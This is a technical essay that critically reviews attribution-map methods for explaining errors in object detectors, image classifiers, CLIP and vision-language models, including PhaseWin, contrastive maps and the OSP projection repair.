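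A patch with a negative gain, like the rug, is below any positive threshold, so the algorithm as printed would discard it immediately. *PhaseWin* states that discarding is rare in practice because the threshold is very low, but that reasoning does not cover patches with negative gains, which are the most interesting ones for explaining an error. If the algorithm drops them all at the start, their order no longer shows which was the most harmful. A patch that is misleading on its own might also have become helpful once its neighbors were visible.

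This is how the two versions compare on failed samples. The full search uses 100 patches in every row.

| Errors | Insertion: full search / PhaseWin, 100 patches / PhaseWin, 50 patches | Success rate, same order | Model runs, same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, misclassified | 0.336 / 0.302 / 0.261 | 69.7% / 63.8% / 51.4% | 10,100 / 2,595 / 477 |
| COCO, missed | 0.210 / 0.216 / 0.180 | 41.3% / 44.4% / 33.8% | 10,100 / 2,160 / 428 |
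| RefCOCO, wrong object | 0.498 / 0.505 / 0.446 | Not reported | 10,100 / 3,164 / 614 |
| LVIS, misclassified | 0.178 / 0.148 / 0.139 | 53.3% / 39.5% / 36.6% | 10,100 / 2,205 / 427 |
| LVIS, missed | 0.116 / 0.094 / 0.079 | 30.2% / 24.7% / 17.0% | 10,100 / 1,509 / 348 |

With 100 patches, PhaseWin needs 3.2 to 6.7 times fewer model runs than the full search. *PhaseWin* also reports a 29-fold reduction, but that figure compares PhaseWin on 50 patches with the full search on 100. With 50 patches, the full search takes 2,550 runs, about 4 to 7 times as many as PhaseWin.

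With 100 patches, PhaseWin beats D-RISE on all five groups of errors using fewer than D-RISE's 5,000 runs, so region search's lead does not come from extra computation. The results with 50 patches are less convincing, because the success rate is close to D-RISE's on the COCO misclassifications and slightly lower on the missed LVIS objects, though PhaseWin then uses at most about a tenth as many runs.

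On the LVIS misclassifications, PhaseWin's success rate is 14 percentage points below the correct figure of 53.3%, the largest drop in success rate for the 100-patch version. The misprinted figure of 43.3% makes this drop look like only 4 points.

On missed COCO objects, PhaseWin succeeded slightly more often than the full search, perhaps because postponing some patches helps it avoid poor early choices. So in at least some of the full search's failures, a suitable set of patches existed but the search did not find it.

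Gu and colleagues show examples in which both searches trace an error to the same misleading region, and they take this as confirmation that the faster version, PhaseWin, remains faithful on failures. The agreement does suggest that PhaseWin approximates the full search well. But because both searches maximize the same F, it isn't independent evidence that the region caused the error.

Instead of relying on the old guarantee, *PhaseWin* assumes that the patches fall into blocks, such as all the patches on one part of an object. The first visible patch from a block brings a large gain, and further patches from the same block add little. New blocks have diminishing returns, and adding a patch never lowers F. The search must also keep at least one patch from every unused block.

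Under these assumptions, and with favorable settings, the search again gets close to 63% of the highest possible F, minus a loss for the small gains within blocks. For a fixed number of blocks, the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of patches.

*PhaseWin* can draw conclusions about the target's score itself only by also assuming that F roughly rises and falls with it. Otherwise, F could be useless for guiding the search. For example, F would be constant if showing any set of patches gave the same score as hiding that set.

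The symmetry of F causes a problem for the new assumptions too. Suppose the bear's two ears form a block. Under the assumptions, showing the left ear first should bring a large gain, and adding it last, when the right ear is already visible, should bring a small one. But the symmetry makes these two gains equal. The assumptions can therefore hold only if every block contains a single patch, so there are as many blocks as patches and the bound on the number of runs becomes quadratic again. This theorem therefore does not explain the measured savings.

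The savings also depend on the model. For Florence-2's correct detections in COCO, with 50 patches, PhaseWin reduced the number of runs only from 2,548 to 2,184. *PhaseWin* attributes this to the growing steps mentioned earlier, since a patch that looks useless at first may matter later, which makes it harder to rule out. Neither group reports results for Florence-2's errors. Explanations of Florence-2's detections would probably be less precise because the model provides no confidence scores. When Chen and colleagues used only IoU in the search on Grounding DINO, the insertion score for correct detections fell from 0.546 to 0.373.

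## One wrong answer, two explanations: the predicted class and the true class

The region search on Grounding DINO always used the true target, so its results cannot show how much the choice of target matters. An experiment in *PhaseWin* can show this, because it explains misclassified images twice, once for the wrong class the model chose and once for the true class.

The models are image classifiers, which give a whole photograph one label and draw no boxes. This makes the comparison cleaner, because changing the target changes only the class, while in a detector it can also change the box. The closest case in detection is a well-placed box with the wrong label, where the right label also tends to start from a low score.

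### The same images, two targets

The photographs come from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes and one label per image. ResNet-101 is a conventional classifier. The other two models are versions of CLIP, which was trained to match images with text and classifies a photograph by comparing it with the class names. CLIP ViT-L/14 uses a transformer, and CLIP RN101 uses a convolutional network.

For each model, the researchers went through the validation images in random order until they had 5,000 correctly classified and 2,000 misclassified ones. They cut each image into 50 patches and used the probability of the target class as its score. These are the insertion scores for a plain gradient, random masking and the full region search:

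| Model | Images and target | Gradient | Random masking | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Correct | 0.440 | 0.636 | 0.824 |
| | Misclassified, predicted class | 0.261 | 0.413 | 0.684 |
| | Misclassified, true class | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.483 |
| CLIP RN101 | Correct | 0.350 | 0.463 | 0.653 |
| | Misclassified, predicted class | 0.189 | 0.254 | 0.483 |
| | Misclassified, true class | 0.061 | 0.098 | 0.275 |
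| ResNet-101 | Correct | 0.465 | 0.608 | 0.793 |
| | Misclassified, predicted class | 0.275 | 0.373 | 0.667 |
| | Misclassified, true class | 0.090 | 0.146 | 0.436 |

On CLIP ViT-L/14, explaining the true class instead of the predicted class lowers the insertion score by 29% for region search, 52% for random masking and 62% for the gradient. The images are the same, so the drops must come from the change of target. The pattern is the same on the other two models, with larger drops.

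The comparison with correct images is less controlled because the photographs differ. Still, the predicted class gets lower scores on errors than on correct images, even though it is the model's top answer in both cases. One likely reason is that the models are less confident when they are wrong.

Deletion scores, where lower is better, move the other way because the true class, like a missed object, has little score to lose. A lower deletion score here therefore doesn't mean a better explanation. For CLIP ViT-L/14, random masking scores 0.161 for the predicted class and 0.052 for the true class. The plain gradient scores 0.097 for the true class on errors, lower than region search's 0.139 on correct images.

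### Why the true class is harder to explain

*PhaseWin* gives two reasons. The true class starts with a weak score, and the method has to find evidence in the image that the model barely uses.

The paper does not give the scores on the full photographs, but its "average highest" scores set an upper limit on them. An "average highest" score is the highest probability the target reaches as a method adds patches, averaged over the images. The last step shows the full photograph, so this score can't be lower than the average probability on the full photograph. Using the lowest published score for each target, we find that CLIP ViT-L/14 gave the true class an average probability of at most 0.32 on the full photographs, and the wrong class at most 0.69. For CLIP RN101, the limits are 0.18 and 0.51.

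A low score affects the methods differently. Random masking works poorly when few masks raise the target's score, as with missed objects. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to the full photograph, where the wrong class scores highest, so it may be a poor guide to what would happen if a large area were hidden. Region search builds up a partial image in which the evidence for the true class can count for more. But the faster version of the search also does worse on the true class. Averaged over the three models, it reaches 87% of the full search's insertion score for that class, compared with 93% for the predicted class.

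The phrase "barely uses" may be misleading, however, because the model may have used all the evidence for the true class and found more for the wrong one. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so the true class can have a low probability just because another class scored higher. Suppose the raw scores are 2 for the true class and 3 for the wrong one, and all other classes have probabilities near 0. The true class then gets a probability of 0.27. If hiding a patch lowers the wrong class's raw score to 1, the true class's probability rises to 0.73, even though its raw score is still 2.

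Grounding DINO is different because it scores each label separately. If hiding a patch raises its score for "bus", the patch was lowering that score directly. So the experiment is a good guide to how hard it is to explain a low-scoring target, but not to why a detector gives the right label a low score.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) suggest a further reason in *Less is More*. In their analysis, the interactions between image regions become more complex when a classifier is wrong, so methods that score regions separately do worse. This could be part of why errors are harder to explain than correct predictions. It explains the gap between the two targets only if the interactions are also more complex for the true class than for the predicted class on the same photograph.

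### A worse explanation or a lower ceiling?

A lower insertion score can mean that the method ranked the patches badly, or that no ranking could have scored much higher. Dividing the insertion score by the highest score reached is a rough way to separate the two. Here are three invented curves, all starting at 0:

| Case | 25% shown | 50% | 75% | 100% | Insertion | Insertion ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
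| Strong target | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Same shape, a quarter of the height | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Same start, but the rest of the image counts against the target | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The division makes the first two cases equal, as it should. The published averages allow the same calculation for the real models, though *PhaseWin* does not report it:

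| Model | Random masking: predicted / true | Region search: predicted / true |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.55 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.65 |
| CLIP RN101 | 0.47 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.57 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.59 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.66 |

On CLIP ViT-L/14, the drop from the predicted class to the true class shrinks from 29% to 15% for region search, and from 52% to 21% for random masking. Much of the original gap therefore comes from lower peaks. Some of the gap remains for every model, but this does not necessarily mean that the maps of the true class are worse by that amount.

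The third invented curve shows why that doesn't follow. Its ranking may be perfect, but the curve must fall again because the model gives the target a low score on the full photograph. This happens on every misclassified image when the target is the true class and region search has found a high peak. The remaining gap could come entirely from how these curves end.

The division can also overstate how well a method does. Each method's highest score comes from its own ranking, so a poor ranking that never reaches a high score is divided by a small number. For the true class on CLIP ViT-L/14, random masking peaks at 0.45 on average and region search at 0.74. If we divide random masking's insertion scores by region search's peaks, they come to 0.46 for the predicted class and 0.27 for the true class, a drop of 42% instead of the 21% we get with its own peaks. Even region search's peaks may be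 too low, since a greedy search can miss the best combination of patches.

Finally, these are ratios of averages, so images with high scores dominate them. Suppose one image has an insertion score of 0.8 and a peak of 1, and another has a score of 0.02 and a peak of 0.1. The average of their ratios is 0.5, but the ratio of their averages is about 0.75. A proper analysis would need the curve for each image, and would compare each ranking with the best one anyone could find for the same image and target.

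Region search raised the average probability of the true class from at most 0.32 to 0.74, so for many errors, the model would probably classify some part of the image correctly. But it also raised the wrong class's average probability from at most 0.69 to 0.89, so a high peak probability for the true class is weak evidence that the model had recognized the object.

### Why this class rather than that one

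Neither target by itself explains why the model preferred one class to the other. Philosophers call questions of the form "why P rather than Q?" contrastive. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that the answer must cite a cause that made the difference between the two outcomes, and that it isn't enough to explain P and then point out that P ruled out Q. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude. Running unusually well at altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie, but not why Johnson beat Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist.

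When a model calls a bus a "truck", the maps for "truck" and "bus" may both highlight the wheels. Both maps may be faithful, but the wheels can explain only why the model chose "truck" rather than "tree", not why it chose "truck" over "bus".

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows this with a photograph of a black-footed albatross. The classifier gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.73 and the correct class 0.22. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the two species both highlighted the bird. When Wang and Wang blurred the parts that the albatross map marked as counting against "albatross", the probability of "albatross" fell below 0.05. When they instead blurred the parts that a contrastive map marked as counting against "albatross", its probability rose to 0.84 and that of "fulmar" fell to 0.002.

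Their method subtracts the maps of all other classes from the map of the target class t:

contrastive map(t) = map(t) − Σ αₛ map(s), where αₛ = pₛ / (1 − pₜ)

Here p is a class's probability, and the sum runs over every class s except t. In the albatross map, "fulmar" has a weight of 0.731 / (1 − 0.221) = 0.94, so the map is almost entirely a comparison with the wrong answer. In the fulmar map, "albatross" has a weight of 0.82.

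Wang and Wang prove that for most gradient methods this is the same, up to scale, as explaining the class's probability instead of its raw score. Some widely used software explains the raw score by default, so it is worth checking which one a tool uses. *PhaseWin* scores probabilities, so its maps of the true class are already partly contrastive.

A larger test used photographs of 200 bird species in which the runner-up class had a probability above 0.1. The runner-up's average share of the top two classes' probability was 0.29. Wang and Wang kept only the parts that a map marked as counting for the runner-up, or only those counting against it, and blurred the rest:

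| Map of the runner-up class | Share after keeping the parts "for" | Share after keeping the parts "against" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Contrastive Grad-CAM | 0.78 | 0.14 |

The ordinary map did not distinguish evidence for the runner-up from evidence against it. This matters for errors because the true class is often the runner-up when a model is wrong, although the test was not limited to errors. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and got similar numbers (0.46 and 0.40 for the ordinary map, 0.76 and 0.20 for the contrastive one). However, their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the originals, probably because the original paper did not describe how its heatmaps were drawn.

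One can also pick a rival class and explain the difference between the two scores directly. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does this with gradient maps. In a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the ordinary maps for "blue grosbeak" and the similar "grandala" were nearly identical because both birds have blue bodies. The map of the difference highlighted the wings, where their colors differ. On a dataset of 525 bird species, hiding the top 5% of pixels in its maps lowered the target class's probability relative to the most similar class's by 0.192, a modest improvement over 0.174 for Grad-CAM.

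Subtracting one finished Grad-CAM map from another gives a different result from subtracting the scores first, because Grad-CAM discards negative values. Suppose a spot on the wing lowers the score for "grosbeak" by 1 and the score for "grandala" by 3. Both finished maps show 0 there, and so does their difference. Finer-CAM subtracts 60% of the "grandala" score before discarding anything, which gives −1 − 0.6 × (−3) = 0.8, so the spot appears on its map. D-RISE discards nothing, so it does not have this problem.

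Some classes are harder to tell apart because the model has little evidence that separates them. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, explained the difference between a classifier's raw scores for "beagle" and "English foxhound", which it often confuses. They scored ten visual patterns, extracted automatically from the model's responses to beagles, rather than image regions. Several patterns raised both scores, so their effects on the difference partly canceled out. One pattern was important for "beagle" in general but did little to separate the two breeds, and another favored "foxhound". More of the patterns favored "beagle" when it was compared with "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed the model confuses with beagles less often.

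This suggests that a model may make errors because it lacks features to separate two classes, which a map of one photograph would not reveal. Visser and colleagues studied images the model had labelled "beagle" rather than a set of errors, and they caution that the exact sizes of their scores may be unreliable. In principle, the same approach would work for a detector's mislabelled box, by explaining the score for "truck" minus the score for "bus" in that box.

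### Using the two targets to debug a model

The two maps are more useful together, but researchers have sometimes inferred the cause of an error from the map for the true class alone. *Less is More* (2024), a paper on region search, used the true species as the target for misclassified birds and described the dark region of the map as the cause of the wrong prediction. The 2025 paper by Chen, Liang and colleagues, which has the same main title, more cautiously calls its results "model-level counterfactual evidence", because they show only that revealing a certain region changes the answer.

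A second map could test the stronger claim. If the dark region caused the error by supporting the wrong class, it should rank high on the map for that class. *PhaseWin* has both rankings for 2,000 errors per model but does not report how much they overlap. Comparing them for a single error could suggest what to check next:

| Where the two maps are high | Possible reason for the error | What to check |
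|---|---|---|
| On different objects | The photograph contains both, and its one label names only one of them | Whether the prediction is really wrong |
| On the object for the true class, on the background for the wrong one | The model relied on context | Cover or replace the background |
| On different parts of the same object | One part resembles the wrong class | Cover that part |
| On the same parts | The two classes share most of their evidence | Make a map of the difference between the scores |

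The true class is unknown at deployment, so of the two explanations, only the one for the predicted class is available. A contrastive map can partly substitute for the other by using the model's runner-up as the rival class. It shows what separated the top two answers, but not whether either is right.

Random masking can reuse its 5,000 model runs for every target, but region search has to start again for each one. Region search took about 1,750 runs per map in this experiment, so with three targets it needs more runs than random masking. A team could save the images on which users report mistakes, have someone label them, and run the extra search for the true class only on those.

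## Attribution maps for a word that matches nothing in the image

Some models give any word a score for any image, even if the word describes nothing in it. An attribution method can map which parts of the image contribute to that score, without a box or a chosen label. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) mapped the word "sheep" in a photograph of a horse and a dog, and common methods still highlighted an animal. Maps of "bird" in a photograph of a giraffe and a zebra also had false highlights.

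Bilgiç and colleagues call this "explanation hallucination" and propose a way to reduce it. But the model's score for "sheep" may come from the horse, in which case the map correctly highlights the horse.

### How CLIP scores a word

CLIP uses one network to turn an image into a vector and another to turn a text into a vector, and scales both vectors to length 1. The score for an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

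Training raises the scores of matching image-caption pairs relative to mismatched pairs, whose captions come from other images in the same batch. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) point out in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* that these captions usually differ so much from the right one that the model can tell them apart without learning fine details. It rarely has to choose between two captions that are identical except that one says "horse" and the other says "sheep".

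Bilgiç and colleagues tested five attribution methods. Grad-CAM, LeGrad, CheferCAM and AttentionCAM trace the score of CLIP or a similar model, SigLIP, back to parts of the image. DAAM uses the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 and averages how strongly the model's attention weights link each part of the image to the word.

### How the horse gets into the map of "sheep"

Let h and s be the text vectors for "horse" and "sheep", and c the cosine between them. We can split s into a part along h and a remainder r at right angles to it:

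s = c × h + r

Now assume that the map is linear in the text vector, so that adding two vectors adds their maps, and doubling a vector doubles its map. Then

map(s) = c × map(h) + map(r)

The map of "sheep" therefore contains a weakened copy of the map of "horse", which Bilgiç and colleagues call a "ghost signal". Across all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names, they found a median cosine of 0.61 and a minimum of 0.10. If "horse" and "sheep" had the median cosine, the map of "sheep" would contain the map of "horse" multiplied by 0.61.

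If the map of "horse" has a value of 10 on the horse, the copy adds 6.1 to the map of "sheep" there. If the remainder adds 2, the total is 8.1, but if it subtracts 5, perhaps because the horse has no wool, the total is 1.1. The remainder has a length of √(1 − 0.61²) = 0.79, so it can outweigh the copy. The derivation therefore shows that the map contains the copy, but not that the copy dominates it.

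The algebra also doesn't depend on which animal is in the photograph. It still holds when the words are swapped, so the map of "horse" contains 0.61 times the map of "sheep".

Bilgiç and colleagues measured a weak relationship between the cosine and the amount of false highlighting, although they write that the cosine "directly" controls it. The correlation was 0.18 to 0.35 across the five methods, so the cosine accounts for about 3% to 12% of the variation (the square of the correlation).

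Two words can also have a high cosine without being similar in meaning. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports that the vectors in such models lie in a narrow cone, with an average cosine well above 0, even when the networks have random weights. Suppose every class name's vector has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part of length 0.78 and a part of its own, which is at right angles to the shared part and to every other name's own part. Any two names then have a cosine of 0.78² = 0.61, so "horse" is as close to "toaster" as to "sheep".

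Real vectors have a common part. According to *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), subtracting the average vector reduces the average cosine between captions to about zero. The common part would add the same pattern to every word's map. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found such a pattern when they mapped an empty string, and it closely resembled the noise in the maps of real words.

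So it would help to make an attribution map for the word "toaster" on the photograph of the horse and the dog as well. If that map also highlights an animal, the resemblance between sheep and horses is probably not the main cause.

### Where the linearity assumption fails

None of the five methods is exactly linear in its usual form.

| Method | What breaks linearity |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Replaces negative values with zero at the end |
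| AttentionCAM | Replaces negative values with zero in the last layer |
| LeGrad | Replaces negative gradients with zero in every layer, then rescales the map |
| CheferCAM | Replaces negative values with zero in every layer, then multiplies the layers' results |
| DAAM | Applies a softmax to the attention scores |

Bilgiç and colleagues acknowledge this for CheferCAM, AttentionCAM and DAAM, but they treat LeGrad as linear in their proof, although the original method (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, *LeGrad*, 2024) is nonlinear.

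LeGrad rescales each finished map to run from 0 to 1, which cancels out the multiplication by 0.61. So if the remainder added nothing, the map of "sheep" would look exactly like the map of "horse", and a viewer couldn't see that the signal behind it was weaker.

Bilgiç and colleagues argue that the methods are still roughly linear for small changes to the text vector, and that their repair makes only small changes. But removing one word whose cosine with the query is 0.6 rotates the query by 37 degrees, which is not obviously small.

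### Removing the shared directions

The repair is called Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP). It changes only the text vector, so it works with many attribution methods and requires no retraining:

1. List concepts that could be confused with the query. In the main version, the language model Gemini 3 Flash lists 40 for each class: 15 that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same photographs, 5 broader categories and 5 narrower ones.
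2. Drop any concept whose cosine with the query is above a cutoff, because removing a near-synonym would also remove the query's own meaning.
3. Find the concept that points most nearly along the query (or directly opposite), and subtract the part of the query that lies along it.
4. Find the concept most aligned with what is left. Subtract from the original query everything that can be built from the concepts chosen so far. Repeat this a set number of times.
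5. Scale the remainder back to length 1, and compute the map from it.

If "horse" is the only concept on the list, step 3 turns s into r, and the copy of the "horse" map disappears. Bilgiç and colleagues conclude that the false highlights "are removed by construction". If the method is linear, this holds for copies that come from the chosen concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that the map is free of other false highlights.

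The cutoff in step 2 can retain the words that cause the most leakage. For LeGrad on CLIP, the cutoff was 0.6, so a word with the median cosine of 0.61 would stay in the query. Bilgiç and colleagues note that cutoffs above 0.9 often reduce false highlights much more, but they chose their settings partly to keep the maps accurate for words that do match something in the image.

The remainder by itself can also highlight the horse. Its vector is at right angles to the vector for "horse", but the horse's shaggy mane might still match the wool-related part of "sheep". Scaling the remainder from length 0.79 back to 1 makes any such match 26% stronger.

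### Better maps of present words, similar maps of absent ones

The main test used 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. For each photograph, Bilgiç and colleagues made one attribution map for the object's class and one for a randomly chosen class absent from the image. They kept the region of each map where values exceeded a threshold and measured its overlap with the outlined object as intersection over union (IoU), in percent. A lower IoU is better for the absent class.

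| Method and model | Present word: before / after | Absent word: before / after | AUROC: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheferCAM, CLIP | 48.7 / 51.3 | 44.9 / 43.0 | 77.6 / 80.1 |
| LeGrad, CLIP | 58.7 / 61.3 | 40.9 / 40.7 | 79.6 / 80.6 |
| Grad-CAM, CLIP | 44.7 / 51.4 | 33.8 / 34.2 | 65.4 / 71.8 |
| AttentionCAM, CLIP | 40.1 / 48.0 | 33.3 / 36.6 | 52.7 / 67.7 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 65.7 / 66.3 | 59.5 / 59.0 | 83.1 / 85.5 |
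| Average of all nine combinations | 48.2 / 51.6 | 40.1 / 40.3 | 70.7 / 75.5 |

Before the repair, CheferCAM's maps on CLIP overlapped with the object almost as much for a word that matched nothing in the image as for the correct word. The repair widened the gap, but the maps for absent words still had a 43% overlap with the object.

On average, the repair improved the maps of present words but left the overlap for absent words at about 40%. That overlap rose in four of the nine combinations. These results don't fit the claim that the method removes false highlights by construction.

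Some of the improvement for present words may come from the threshold that turns a map into a region. Bilgiç and colleagues tuned this threshold for each method and each way of building the concept list. But the scores before the repair were almost always identical across lists, even where the thresholds differed. This suggests that only the repaired maps benefited from a tuned threshold.

AUROC avoids that problem because it uses no threshold. It is the chance that a random pixel on the object, in the map of the present word, has a higher value than a random pixel that should be dark. The pixels that should be dark include the whole map of the absent word and the background in the map of the present word. If the object fills 30% of the photograph, that background makes up 41% of them (0.7 out of 1.7). AUROC can therefore rise when the map of the present word improves, even if the map of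 the absent word stays the same.

The average gain of 4.9 points falls to 3.6 without AttentionCAM on CLIP, which started close to the 50% expected by chance. On COCO, the repair lowered LeGrad's AUROC on CLIP by up to 3.7 points with three of the four ways of building the list.

### A study with 200 participants

Bilgiç and colleagues also tested whether people could tell which word a map was for. They chose 50 photographs, each with at least two different objects. For each photograph, they made maps for two of the objects and for one absent object, using all five methods with and without the repair. The 200 participants saw a map without its word and chose which object the model was focusing on, with "None of them" as a third option. They rated their confidence, learned the right answer, and then rated how well the map had helped them understand it.

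Participants were more accurate and more confident with the repair, and they rated the maps higher (p < 0.001 for all three differences). From the published test statistic, we calculate that the repair accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy, excluding variation due to the attribution method.

However, the concept lists in this study were much more favorable than Gemini's, because they contained only the two objects in the photograph and the absent one. When the query was "sheep", the method could subtract exactly "horse" and "dog", which were also the two wrong answers available to participants. Someone who doesn't know what is in an image can't make such a list. A fairer test would use the same general list for every photograph.

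The scoring also assumes that a good map of "sheep" should lead people to answer "None of them". If the model's score for "sheep" does depend on the horse, the scoring counts a faithful map as a failure.

### Is the map wrong, or the model?

The derivation that is supposed to show an error in the map applies to the model's score as well. CLIP's score is linear in the text vector, so we can split it in the same way:

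score(s) = c × score(h) + score(r)

This is exact, unlike the maps, which require approximations. It would not apply as directly to a detector such as Grounding DINO, which mixes text and image features before it scores a box. If the horse raises the score for "horse", it also raises the score for "sheep" by 0.61 times as much, unless the remainder offsets it. A faithful map of the "sheep" score should include that contribution.

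There is other evidence that CLIP's scores respond to things the text doesn't mention. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared images of the same class in which a certain part, such as a tail, was or wasn't visible. Gianni Franchi is an author of both this paper and the one that proposes OSP. These are the average CLIP scores for the name of the part:

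| Images | Part visible | Part not visible, same class | Other class, which lacks the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |

The score depended on the class of the object and hardly at all on whether the part was visible. If a photograph of a fox scores high for "tail" when no tail is visible, the score must come from something else, probably the rest of the fox. An attribution map that highlights the fox would then correctly show what the model used.

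Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness with whole captions. They gave CLIP one correct caption and 27 altered ones for each image. Most of the altered captions mentioned absent objects, and the rest left out an object or changed a detail. The widely used ViT-L/14 version ranked the correct caption first for only 19.0% of images, where guessing would give 3.6%. Further training on such captions raised a smaller version's accuracy from 14.3% to 82.5%, so the weakness is not inherent in comparing two vectors.

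That retrained model would also help test the maps. If the same attribution method, when applied to it, no longer highlighted the horse for "sheep", the original highlight probably came from the model rather than the method.

But attribution methods can also be wrong. Li and colleagues found that simple maps of CLIP often gave the background higher values than the object, even when the word matched the image. So we can't assume that every highlight in a map for "sheep" marks a region that contributed to the score.

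The model may also have made no error. CLIP might score the photograph 0.27 for "horse" and 0.21 for "sheep", which is the right order. The two maps would then look equally strong only because they were rescaled. Printing the score beside each map, or using one color scale for both, would show the difference.

### Hiding the animals

To find out whether the map or the model is at fault, we could hide both animals and measure the score for "sheep" again. Here is an invented example:

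| | Score for "horse" | Score for "sheep" |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Animals hidden, if the map was faithful | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Animals hidden, if the map was wrong | 0.15 | 0.21 |

We would also hide an equal area of grass for comparison, and use a rectangle or a realistic fill so that no horse-shaped patch remains. The 4,276 photographs already have outlines of their objects, so the test could cover all of them.

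*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on the same kind of measurement. The method finds the region of an image that matches a concept, hides it, and records how much the model's output changes. It also adjusts the text vectors by subtracting their average and removing their overlap, but it uses the adjusted vectors only to find and hide the region, and it measures the output of the unaltered model.

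For absent words, we would skip the method's search for the region that best matches the concept, because we already know which region to hide. The method also tries seven ways of filling the hidden area and keeps the one that changes the image's vector most nearly in the direction of the concept. With "sheep" as the concept, this would favor the fill that lowers the "sheep" score, so we would have to choose the fill in advance.

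Bilgiç and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on CLIP, with blur as the fill. They made the maps with the altered query but measured the score with the original one, which is the right way to check whether a repaired map still fits the original model. The difference between insertion and deletion scores rose from 0.6 to 2.6 points for AttentionCAM and from 4.0 to 5.1 for Grad-CAM, and stayed at 6.6 for LeGrad. So the altered query can be slightly better than the original at finding the regions that the original score depends on. But Bilgiç and colleagues do not report separate results for absent words, where the repair is meant to darken regions that may actually affect the score.

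### What a map of an altered query explains

After the repair, the map explains the score for the remainder, which is only one part of the original score for "sheep". It shows what in the image supports "sheep" beyond what "sheep" shares with the listed concepts. If we add "goat" to the list, the map may change.

That can still be a useful question. It resembles the one answered by contrastive explanations of classifiers, which leave out evidence that two classes share. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) also project the model's representation of the input, in their case to keep only the features that distinguish two possible decisions of a text classifier. They explicitly present the result as an answer to why the model chose one label over another.

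Suppose a CLIP-based image search returns the photograph of the horse and the dog for the query "sheep". A developer who wants to know why needs the map for the original query. If the horse raised the score, that map should highlight it, but the repaired map might not. The repaired map would be more useful for checking whether the photograph contains any evidence specific to sheep.

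## Hallucinated objects in vision-language models: evidence from the image and from inside the model

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and generates text. It may mention an object that is absent from the image, describe a real object as having the wrong color or material, or output the coordinates of a box around the wrong thing. Each word it generates depends on the preceding words as well as the image, so a heatmap over the image may not show the full cause of an error.

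### How an absent object gets into the text

The model turns the image into vectors called visual tokens and places them in one sequence with the prompt. It then gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025) points out that the trained weights also encode regularities from the training data, including spurious ones.

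Suppose a photograph shows a plate and a knife but no fork. The caption so far is "a plate with a knife and", and the model's next word is "fork". These probabilities are invented:

| What we change | Probability of "fork" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 |
| Hide the knife in the photograph | 0.78 |
| Replace the whole photograph with plain gray | 0.74 |
| Change the earlier words to "a plate beside a" | 0.10 |

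An attribution map of "fork" hides parts of the image and keeps the earlier words fixed. Here it would be almost flat.

The knife in the photograph may still have contributed to "fork", because the model wrote "knife" after processing the image, and "knife" then led to "fork". A map computed with the earlier words held fixed does not capture this indirect effect. To measure the whole effect, we would hide the knife and let the model write the caption again from the start.

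The same applies when a model writes a box as text. Once the first two coordinates have put a corner beside the wrong person, the other two are mostly determined by them. A map for the last coordinate may highlight that person without showing why the model put the first corner there.

### Mapping a single word

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, present EAGLE, which adapts the greedy region search used on Grounding DINO to generated text. We choose one or more words, and the method ranks about 64 image patches by how much they support those words. For a single word, the score of a set of patches S is

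F(S) = p(word | only S visible) + 1 − p(word | S hidden)

The prompt and the earlier words stay the same throughout.

When Qwen2.5-VL-7B captioned COCO photographs, EAGLE's insertion score for object words was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the best older method. The highest point of EAGLE's map fell inside the object's box 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the best older method on that measure. EAGLE took about seven minutes to produce a map, while the older methods took between 5 seconds and a minute. The object words all named objects that annotators had boxed, so the results provide little evidence about hallucinated words.

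EAGLE also estimates whether a word came from the image or from language. It adds the patches back in ranked order, records the word's probability after each step, subtracts the lowest of these probabilities from all of them, and adds up the results. A high total is supposed to mean that the word depended on the image. Here is an invented example with four patches:

| Word | Blank image | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Influence of the image |
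|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "banana" | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| "of" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
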